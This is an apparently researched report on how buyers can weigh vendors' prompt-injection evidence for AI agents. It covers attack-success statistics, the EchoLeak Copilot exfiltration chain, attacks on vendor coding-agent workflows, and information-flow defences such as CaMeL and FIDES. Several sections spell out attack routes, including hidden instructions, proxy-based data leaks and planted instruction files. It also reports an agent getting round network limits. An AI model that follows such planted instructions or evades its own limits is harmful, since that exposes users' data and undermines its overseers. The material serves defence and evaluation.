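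Anthropic gives no task completion rate for the browser test, so a reader can't tell how much legitimate work auto mode blocks. Earlier system cards included a bug bounty in which outsiders attacked the latest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the card.

The results support the claim that auto mode stopped a demanding set of attacks in Anthropic's own browser product in mid-2026, which is narrower than the headline's claim. They don't show that prompt injection is solved, and they don't extend to other surfaces. With the probes on, attackers still broke 4 of 40 coding scenarios and 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios.

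### Why figures from different developers cannot be ranked

Opus 5's rate in the browser (3.70%) and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on OpenAI's indirect tests (3.77%) are close but not directly comparable. Anthropic's figure comes from human-written attacks on a browser agent with its safeguards removed, while OpenAI's is an average over automated attacks in several of its own environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

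Sol alone has a wide range of published rates.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Reported by | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker | TechRepublic, from OpenAI's card | 0.05% |
| Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks, 1 attempt | Anthropic | 3.1% |
| OpenAI's indirect tests | TechRepublic, from OpenAI's card | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks, 15 attempts | Anthropic | 20.0% |
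| Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, 15 attempts | OpenAI | 27.0% |

The lowest figure has little bearing on the email assistant, whose owner is the victim and not the attacker.

Changing the test can also reverse a ranking. On OpenAI's indirect tests of the three versions of GPT-5.6, attack success was 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, with 15 attempts, it was 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. All three models come from one developer, so differences between companies can't explain the reversal.

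Direct attacks can produce similar reversals. Cisco tested 15 models with single harmful prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies. Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate on single prompts, at 2.19%, but its rate rose to 11.16% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but was the most resistant model in conversations, at about 8%, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its rate in conversations. Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that disclosed this kind of difference.

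Even benchmarks from the same company can contain different attacks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic reported 2.0% for Opus 5 on a smaller set of attacks; OpenAI's set also included attacks from a later competition. Both companies tested Sol, so Astra's rate on the smaller set can be roughly estimated. Astra's rate was 31% of Sol's on the larger set, and Sol's was 20.0% on the smaller set, which would put Astra's at about 6%. This suggests that Opus 5 was more resistant than Astra, particularly since Astra had safeguards on and Opus 5 did not. But the estimate assumes that the added attacks changed Astra's and Sol's rates by the same proportion, which nobody has tested.

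Anthropic also notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks for one of its comparisons. Participants had tuned some of the attacks to Gemini, so its result isn't directly comparable with those of models they never saw.

A shared test run by one outside organisation, such as Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, avoids many of these problems. But its rates shouldn't go in the same table as the cards' rates. In Anthropic's July card, Opus 5 did better than every other model tested. iAfrica reported that in the tracker's later results, Anthropic's models came close behind two from Google. The new Google models may be better, but the attacks may also have changed.

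### Self-reporting and gaps in disclosure

A developer that publishes its own results chooses the tests, the attackers and the models to compare. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks in every release since GPT-5.3. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to test them. Between Sol and Astra, attack success on OpenAI's indirect tests fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold drop. On Gray Swan's attacks, with 15 attempts, it fell only about threefold. The different numbers of attempts explain little of this gap, because converting Gray Swan's rates to single attempts raises the factor only to about 3.5.

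Part of the improvement on OpenAI's tests may therefore be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack. The outside result still suggests that Astra is substantially more resistant than Sol. In its tests of known jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. It describes no such split for prompt injection. A split would help readers tell whether a model resists prompt injection in general or has learned to resist a particular attacker.

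Developers also retire tests when recent models score too well on them to reveal differences. Anthropic has stopped reporting the older Gray Swan benchmark for this reason, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own. This is sensible, but it makes progress hard to follow from card to card. A developer could help by running both the old and new tests for one release.

Some cards contain too little to interpret. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published a single robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4, according to VentureBeat. Robustness is the share of attacks that fail, so attack success rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Without more detail, a buyer can't tell why. VentureBeat also reports that Google and Meta put no prompt injection rate in their cards. A missing rate could mean that the developer ran no test, or ran one and disliked the result, so it isn't evidence of safety.

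Detailed disclosure can put a careful developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic's 31.5% figure for Opus 4.8 made an alarming headline, while companies that published nothing gave journalists no number to quote. But an unfavourable result generally deserves more trust than a favourable one, because a seller has little reason to publish it unless it is true. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reported worse coding results than for Opus 4.7, and in the Opus 5 card it reported that the cheaper Sonnet 5 resists coding attacks slightly better than Opus 5. These admissions make selective reporting less likely, though they don't rule it out.

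The authorship of outside tests deserves the same attention. The paper on Gray Swan's 2025 competition, by Dziemian and colleagues, lists employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among its authors. Involving several rivals makes it harder for any one of them to tilt the test in its favour, but they may still share an interest in tests that their models can pass.

System cards describe models, but many agents on sale were built on those models by other companies. The AI Agent Index, a survey of deployed agents, records what the agents' developers have published, including safety results and outside testing. Readers can use it to check whether a seller has published anything about the finished product or is relying on the model developer's card.

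Finally, a prompt injection rate doesn't count leaks that happen without an attacker. Astra leaked data at a rate of 4.3% when OpenAI tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Giving the agent a policy on when to ask the user for approval reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% but left the rate of data leaks practically unchanged, at 4.5%. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't estimate what happens in an ordinary office. The claim about the email assistant covers only mail that it sends in response to a hostile message, so a buyer who is worried about leaks of any kind needs a second claim, with its own evidence.

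## EchoLeak and coding-agent workflows, where separate checks did not secure the whole

Products built on a model add their own controls, and a seller may offer separate evidence for each. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an attack can get past several such controls in a row. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their mail, files and chats and passing it to a language model. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. Microsoft published the flaw in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

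### Four controls on one path

The theft began when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the hostile email along with internal documents. The employee's browser then sent out confidential data when it automatically requested an image that Copilot's answer referred to. "Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, but they did have to use Copilot. Four controls should have prevented or revealed the theft.

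| Control | What it was supposed to guarantee | Why the guarantee failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | No hostile instructions reach the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link removal | No answer contains a link to an outside site | The filter recognised fewer ways of writing a link than the chat window did |
| Limits on image loading | The browser sends nothing to unapproved sites | An approved Microsoft site ran a service that passed requests on to other sites |
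| Source references | The employee can see what an answer is based on | The model wrote the references, and it obeyed an instruction to omit the email |

The third failure involved a service that Teams, Microsoft's chat program, normally uses to fetch outside images for link previews, according to a Microsoft employee quoted in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim found a second approved service, in SharePoint, that also passed requests on, but only after the targeted employee had accepted an invitation.

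EchoLeak took data out of Copilot through the window that displayed its answers. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a buyer who checked only its list of tools might have missed this route and concluded that Copilot lacked one part of the lethal trifecta, the ability to communicate externally. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products, so the route was not new.

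### The fix and the later case study

The copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying that Aim's report had allowed the company to address the problem before it affected customers. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had no patch to install or inspect. As far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack.

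Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair about five months after the report. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was a very long time to fix such a flaw. He said the delay was partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, later assembled the public information about the case and proposed eight defences, with a table of the attack steps that each should block. One sentence refers to "our tests", but they say elsewhere that they ran no experiments and did not reproduce the attack. The table therefore contains predictions, some of them doubtful. Reddy and Gujral predict that a strict image policy would close the gap in the list of approved sites, but Copilot already had an image policy, and a stricter one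 would have helped only if it had also excluded the Teams service. They also predict that labelling outside text will stop a model from acting on instructions in it, although adaptive attacks defeated Spotlighting, a defence of this kind.

### Coding agents in the vendors' own repositories

In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security, who builds agents for automated security testing, described related failures in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These agents run automatically in a code repository, for example to sort bug reports that anyone can file. Nobody approves each action, so the vendor decides in advance which actions are safe. The workflows also hold secrets, such as repository access keys. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Meged tested the vendors' own repositories in the configurations they ship by default.

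*Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on his talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, explains which assumptions failed. Anthropic's workflow put commands through 23 checks for signs of trickery. The checks examined a command's text, but a pre-approved program could do things with harmless-looking text that the checks did not cover. Anthropic then removed most commands from the workflow. Claude Code still approved commands that only read files, and some of these commands could read files outside the project's folder. Another feature published the results of the agent's tool calls, and this combined with the file access to expose the secrets. When Meged first reported the file reading alone, Anthropic replied that it had never meant the restriction on file reading to be a security barrier.

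After Anthropic closed the publishing route, Meged found another. Claude Code let the agent fetch pages from about 98 pre-approved sites without asking, on the assumption that requests to reputable sites would not leak information. But strangers can publish on one of those sites, Hugging Face, and the agent's requests could carry information to them. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) records a matching flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.163.

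Google's workflow removed secrets from the agent's process but left them readable in another process on the same machine. It also checked its list of permitted tools when registering the tools but didn't enforce the list when the agent used them. Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has the maximum severity of 10.0.

OpenAI had divided the work between two agents. The first read the stranger's bug report and had no access to secrets, and the second held an access token. Ordinary code checked the first agent's answer before the second started. But the agents shared a folder, so the first could leave a file there that the second would load as instructions.

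In response, Anthropic patched its software three times in about three months and paid a bounty each time. Google redesigned how Gemini CLI, its coding agent, decides what to trust, even though the change could break customers' existing workflows. OpenAI gave the two agents separate copies of the repository, made the agents' environment read-only and added the instruction file to its list of protected files.

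### Why separate miss rates do not multiply

Suppose the email assistant has three filters. In separate tests, they miss 10%, 5% and 2% of hostile emails. The seller multiplies these rates:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

This seems to bring the assistant to the edge of the rate in its security claim. But the correct formula is

P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first missed) × P(third misses, if the first two missed).

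The seller's shortcut gives the same answer only if an email that passes one filter is no more likely than any other to pass the next. Suppose an attacker built 100 of every 10,000 hostile emails to pass all three filters, and the filters' misses are unrelated for the other 9,900.

| Out of 10,000 hostile emails | All misses unrelated | 100 emails built to pass all three |
|---|---|---|
| First filter misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
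| Second filter misses | 500 | 500 |
| Third filter misses | 200 | 200 |
| All three miss | 1 | About 100 |

Testing each filter separately gives the same results in both cases, but the system fails a hundred times as often in the second. Those three miss rates are compatible with any system miss rate from 0 to 2%, because no more emails can pass all three filters than pass the third. That upper limit holds only for the mix of emails in the test. If every hostile email comes from the attacker who has beaten all three filters, they all get through.

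Using very different filters doesn't remove this problem. In EchoLeak, the classifier examined incoming text, the link filter examined the answer and the image policy governed the browser. The researchers found a way past each and combined them. In the example, random attempts would pass the three filters once in 10, 20 and 50 tries respectively. An attacker who has to pass all three at once by luck needs about 10,000 tries on average, while one who can work on each filter separately needs about 80 (10 + 20 + 50).

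More filters still make an attack harder, and wording that passes one filter may trigger another. Gruss told Goldman that Aim spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. But an attacker has to do that work only once and can then use the result against many customers. A seller should therefore report how many attacks passed all the controls together, in a test where the attackers could study each one.

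In Meged's cases, perfect scores on every check might not have been enough either. A command classified as read-only may indeed only read a file, and publishing the agent's results may be a sensible default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged told Help Net Security. "Together, they’re an exfiltration chain." Nobody had checked what would happen to a secret once the agent had read it. Because each step passes its own test, a tester has to follow the data from one step to the next to find such a failure.

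### What a clean incident record shows

Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak is reassuring only if Microsoft would have noticed an attack. The employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image, and no mention of the email. The stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's Teams service, so Microsoft may have had records to search. Microsoft did not explain how it reached its conclusion in either its advisory or its statement to Fortune.

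The weight of a clean record depends on how likely someone is to notice a leak. Suppose an unsafe product leaks five times a year, and each leak has a 10% chance of being noticed. The chance of a year without a known incident is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. A safe product always has such a year, so a clean record is about 1.7 times (1 ÷ 0.59) as likely if the product is safe. That would raise a buyer's confidence that the product is safe from 30% to 42%. If each leak had a 90% chance of being noticed, the same record would be almost conclusive.

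Those figures also apply only when somebody is attacking. A product can have a clean record because it is new and nobody has tried to attack it, or because its leaks leave no trace. Meged said that his final route to Anthropic's secrets left no logs. A public record can also be clean because vendors publish little. VibecodedThis reports in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* that three vendors paid bounties for another such attack without issuing advisories. A seller who cites a clean record should explain what a leak would look like in its records and who checks for one.

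### What patches and bounties show

A patch shows that the vendor takes reports seriously and has closed at least one route, but it is much weaker evidence that no similar routes remain. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) described a flaw in Claude Code's list of trusted sites that let the software accept some addresses that merely resembled trusted ones. The flaw that MITRE recorded in June concerned the same feature, but involved an address that was on the list.

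Microsoft disclosed more Copilot flaws after EchoLeak. One advisory from 2026 uses almost the same wording as the EchoLeak advisory to describe a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information. Another is *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. The descriptions are too short to show whether the EchoLeak fix was incomplete, but they do show that it didn't end leaks from Copilot.

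Meged said that each of Anthropic's patches showed him where to look next, because it revealed what Anthropic now considered safe. He didn't think the fixes were lazy, and he thought Anthropic was right to pay, but he objected that paying for one finding at a time lets a vendor treat each as an isolated bug. A bounty is good evidence that the vendor accepted the finding. But when the same researcher collects several for reaching the same secrets by different routes, a buyer should expect that more routes exist. The buyer would learn more from how long skilled testers need to find the next route than from the number of bugs fixed.

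Some fixes deserve more credit because they remove a route of attack no matter what the model does. After OpenAI separated its two agents' folders, the first agent could no longer leave instructions there for the second, however they were worded. Meged recommends that software check whether something is safe when using it, instead of relying on a label from an earlier component.

### Controls that persuade the model and limits enforced outside it

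A warning in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and a second model that reviews the agent's actions can also be fooled. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's security testers examined several agents over six months and routinely defeated both kinds of control, often just by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. NVIDIA recommends limits that ordinary software enforces and the agent cannot change, such as blocking all outbound connections except those on a short list. It also recommends credentials that expire quickly and permit only the current task.

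These two kinds of control need different tests. Testing a warning or a reviewing model takes many attacks and produces a success rate, which may change with the next attacker or model version. To test an outside limit, the tester can assume that the attacker already controls the model, and replace the model with a simple program that attempts everything the limit should prevent. For blocked connections, the program tries to reach addresses that aren't on the allowed list, using every type of connection the machine supports. For credentials, it uses the email assistant's own access token to try to open a colleague's mailbox, then tries the token again after it should have expired. If any attempt succeeds, the claim that the limit prevents it is false. If the limit blocks a request, that is stronger evidence than a model's refusal, because the same software with the same settings should refuse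 the same request every time.

Such a test has to use the system as it runs. An inspector who had read only Google's list of permitted tools would have thought the software enforced a restriction that it didn't.

Even a limit that works perfectly blocks only one way for data to get out. When the agents' outbound connections were blocked, NVIDIA's testers had to work entirely through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. But they still often got the agent to reveal credentials in the chat, because it could read them. Keeping the credentials where the agent can't read them would prevent this. An email assistant, however, needs to read private mail, and its replies leave through a mail server that the network rules have to allow. Blocking other connections would not stop it from putting private mail in a reply to a stranger, so it also needs a separate limit on recipients.

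The list of permitted destinations also needs checking. The image policy in the EchoLeak case was an outside limit, enforced by the browser, and it failed because an approved site forwarded requests. The policy had 29 different entries, several of which covered every address under a domain. According to a roundup of incidents that SC Media summarised, OpenAI's agents similarly got round network restrictions in July 2026 through an internal service for software packages. An inspector should find out whether each approved destination forwards what it receives, whether strangers can publish there and whether outsiders can see a trace of each request. For the email assistant, this includes checking whether any approved recipient is a mailing list with outside members or a mailbox that forwards automatically to a private account.

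## CaMeL and FIDES, which trace data to its source

People found the failures in coding agents by following the data from one step to the next. Software can do part of this tracing while an agent runs. Source traceability is the ability to tell which input a piece of data, a statement or an action came from. It covers two techniques that support very different claims.

Information flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity as it enters the system, passes the labels on to everything computed from that data, and enforces rules in code about where labelled data may go. It can show that a stranger's email could not have determined the recipient of a message. Attribution works backwards from a finished answer or a proposed action to estimate which input caused it, such as which email probably determined the recipient.

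### How CaMeL carries out one request

The best-known system of the forward kind is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

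1. A planning model reads the request, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address from it, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email, stores it in a variable and tags the variable with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and must return an email address. Hidden instructions can change which address comes back, but they cannot add a step to the program.
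4. The interpreter gives the address the same tags as the email it came from.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "send only to trusted recipients". If the address is unknown, it can ask the user.

Willison proposed the split between the two models in 2023. The CaMeL paper points out that the split alone is not enough, because an attacker who controls the email can substitute another address, and the correct program will then send the message to the wrong person. The tags and the policy check are meant to prevent this.

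An assistant built this way should not have sent the resignation letter in the Atlas demonstration. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, so the planning model would have written a program that reads the new messages and answers them. No email could have added a step to that program to send a letter to the chief executive.

### Trust and secrecy labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model chooses one action at a time. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels and uses them to control what the model sees and does. The trust label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The secrecy label can be "public" or "secret", or a list of the people allowed to read the data.

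When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, then only the people on both lists may read a text based on the two:

{Anna, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dan} = {Ben, Carla}.

Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential action only if it is based on trusted data. The second allows information to be sent through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read that information. This limits what a hijacked agent can disclose, though it doesn't stop prompt injection by itself. Policies can also treat parts of an action differently, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing its text to draw on a web search.

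These labels would soon stop an ordinary agent from acting, because once its model has read one stranger's email, everything it does next counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planning model and shows it only the name of a variable, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can ask a second model that has no tools and limit the answer to, say, yes or no. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

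### Security results and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack counts below exclude cases they judged AgentDojo to have scored wrongly. The last column is an unweighted average over AgentDojo's four environments.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Average tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 84.3% |
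| Ordinary agent, policies enforced | 0 | 37.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 0 | 59.0% | 50.0% |

The policies stopped the attacks even when applied to a basic agent. FIDES makes it possible to complete some of the tasks that the policies would otherwise block. The FIDES paper reports that the system completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. Its task completion rate is still about 34 percentage points lower than that of the undefended agent. With a better planning model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent under policies grew to 16 points.

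The count of zero successful attacks also depends on the policies chosen. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies on. Costa and colleagues discounted cases where the policy allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message with no link or secret information, or where the attack only altered some text. That is fair when judging whether FIDES enforces its policies, but a buyer who doesn't want strangers to send Slack messages through the agent would count some of these cases as successful attacks.

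An email assistant might lose more tasks than the Workspace figure indicates. The agent has to look at the data to decide what to do next in only 5% of Workspace tasks, compared with 44% in Banking. A request like "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" depends entirely on the agent doing this.

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, independently reran it on the Banking tasks with two newer models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs with each model, about half as many as with the policies off. Some attacked runs never finished, so the security result covers only part of the test. They also cite a test by the developers of TypeGuard, another system, in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks. Both groups were promoting rival designs and had little reason to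 tune CaMeL's policies, so a careful customer might get better results.

Garby and colleagues also looked at what the attack scores measure. AgentDojo's Banking environment has 144 pairs of a user task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so fixing the plan in advance is enough to defeat it. Only the other 47 pairs test the policies. Even if a system resists the attacks in all 47, its true resistance rate could be as low as 92.4%, at 95% confidence. An email assistant has to be able to send mail, so fixing the plan usually won't stop an attacker who wants mail sent, and stopping the attack will depend on the policies.

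*The Framing Gap* (2026) compares an agent modelled on CaMeL's core, which splits the planner from the reader, with one protected by SecAlign, a trained defence. Using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the split agent leaked the secret in 0% of one family of attacks, while the SecAlign agent leaked it in 32.5%. The test did not include CaMeL's full interpreter.

A 0% attack success rate for a filter shows only that the attacks in the test failed. CaMeL and FIDES should score 0% however an attack is worded, because of how the software works. Tests are still useful for finding mistakes in the software, but the seller's claim rests mainly on the argument about the design.

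### What the proofs cover

The central property for controlling an agent's actions is what Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). An agent has this property if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a branch. CaMeL has control-flow integrity because its planning model writes the whole plan as a program before the agent reads anything untrusted.

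Data protection is harder to prove. CaMeL has no soundness theorem, that is, no proof that its tags catch every way one value can affect another. Its developers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for future work.

Costa and colleagues do have a formal result for the label tracking behind FIDES, called explicit secrecy. Take two versions, d₁ and d₂, of all the data the agent can reach, which differ only in their secrets. Let g be the effect of one particular sequence of steps by the agent. Explicit secrecy says that

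if d₁ and d₂ look the same to an outsider, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also look the same.

Changing a secret changes nothing an outsider can see, as long as the agent takes the same actions. But the secret may affect which actions the agent takes. If an assistant books a taxi to the hospital only when it finds an appointment letter, the taxi company learns something about the letter. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding nearly every public action after the agent had read a secret. The proof also leaves out the timing and size of network traffic, and it treats the model as deterministic, which deployed models usually are not.

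Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for agents written in their own small programming language, LLMbda. It covers what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of actions, and it allows for the model's randomness. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The property still doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from whether the agent finishes.

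### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

All of these results are conditional. For the email assistant, the conditions could fail in the following ways.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The policy is correct | An approved address forwards mail to outsiders |
| The labels are correct | The software trusts a colleague's email that quotes a stranger |
| The user's request is honest | Somebody persuades the owner to paste in a harmful instruction |
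| The interpreter is sound | A value loses its tag on the way through the program |

Labels are easier to get right in a benchmark than in a company's own mailboxes. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant that no attack could arrive through a wrongly trusted field, so the tests don't measure how often a company would mislabel its own data. They also mention that a system might upgrade a document to "trusted" after an injection detector has passed it. That would let the agent do more, but the guarantee would be no better than the detector, and adaptive attacks usually got past the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

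FIDES also treats tool descriptions as trusted. If customers can install tools written by strangers, that assumption is false and the proof doesn't apply. Sakib and colleagues' results show that some models are very vulnerable to hostile text in tool descriptions.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's first message is harmless. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that an attacker can reach the planning model by phishing the employee who types the request, and proposes screening each request for suspicious phrases and links. This screen would have the same weaknesses as other filters.

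The assumption that has demonstrably failed is that the interpreter tracks data correctly. Garby and colleagues describe two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. When a secret decides whether the program changes a variable, CaMeL tags the variable only if the change happens, although a skipped change reveals the secret just as well. The other leak comes from a loop outside the tracked program that retries a plan after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Both are implementation flaws that programmers can fix, but they show that a system with a sound design and a perfect AgentDojo score can still leak.

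If a buyer is 95% sure of each of the four assumptions, the chance that all four hold is between 80% and 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. A flawless proof cannot raise that chance, and testing another thousand attacks of the AgentDojo type would hardly change it. The buyer would learn more by checking a sample of labels against the real origin of the messages.

### What an attacker can still do

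Some attacks remain possible even if every assumption holds. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. If one of the emails is hostile, it can't change the recipient, but it can change the summary. Costa and colleagues describe an instruction that leaves the summary empty; an instruction could as easily insert a false deadline. A policy could require the message text to be trusted too, but then the assistant could never summarise mail from outside. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final output, so a false statement can reach the owner, who may act on it.

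Other requests let a document determine what the agent does. If a user says "pay the bill in this file" and an attacker has replaced the bill, the agent does what the user asked by paying it. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both of this type. CaMeL's developers also recorded two successful attacks in their evaluation. One was the same payment case, which they consider outside their threat model. In the other, the agent had only quoted a hotel review that contained the text AgentDojo was searching for.

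In an extreme case, Garby and colleagues turned off CaMeL's policies and asked it to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. In two attacked runs, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so an attacker could use the file to select any tool without adding anything to the plan. Control-flow integrity gives little protection when the plan already permits everything, and only the policies can help then.

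Agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks have a milder form of the same problem. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a program that allows for pop-ups, missing buttons and failed clicks. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. An attacker can use a fake button or pop-up to send the agent down one of these existing branches. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies help little here because the same click can log in or delete a file. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. A desktop agent advertised as using "CaMeL" therefore offers a weaker guarantee, and loses more performance, than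 an agent that uses only named tools such as "send email".

The proof does not cover whether exceptions to the policy are right. When the policy blocks an action in the benchmarks, the task usually fails. A product can instead ask the owner to approve the action, and an owner who is tired of such questions may approve them all. Randori lets its planning model declare a piece of untrusted data trusted. Three of the 16 Banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which Randori cannot do without such a declaration, but both successful attacks used one too. An assurance should therefore state how often exceptions occur in normal use and who or what grants them.

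### When one protected agent passes work to another

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a system is secure if each of its agents runs CaMeL. They built one with three agents: a coordinator, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database couldn't affect the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

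CaMeL had worked as designed within each agent, but the label was lost when one agent handed the data to the other. The experiment ran without data policies, but a policy that trusts addresses supplied by the user would still have allowed the outsider's address, because the messaging agent treated it as if its user had typed it.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction channel, and the tags stay attached to the data as it moves. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, with 949 attacked cases per model.

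| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and to 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the two defences is about nine attacks in 4,745 cases, but all of those attacks succeeded because of the flaw that multi-CaMeL removes, which is better evidence of an improvement than the small difference in rates. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so its results can't show whether CaMeL works.

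On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Stronger models seem better at writing a complete plan in advance, but they still fail tasks where the need for another step becomes clear only partway through.

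The guarantee covers agents arranged in a tree, where each receives work only from the one above it. It doesn't yet extend to agents that talk to each other freely or share storage. The OpenAI workflow that Meged attacked used a shared folder, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave that kind of handover for future work.

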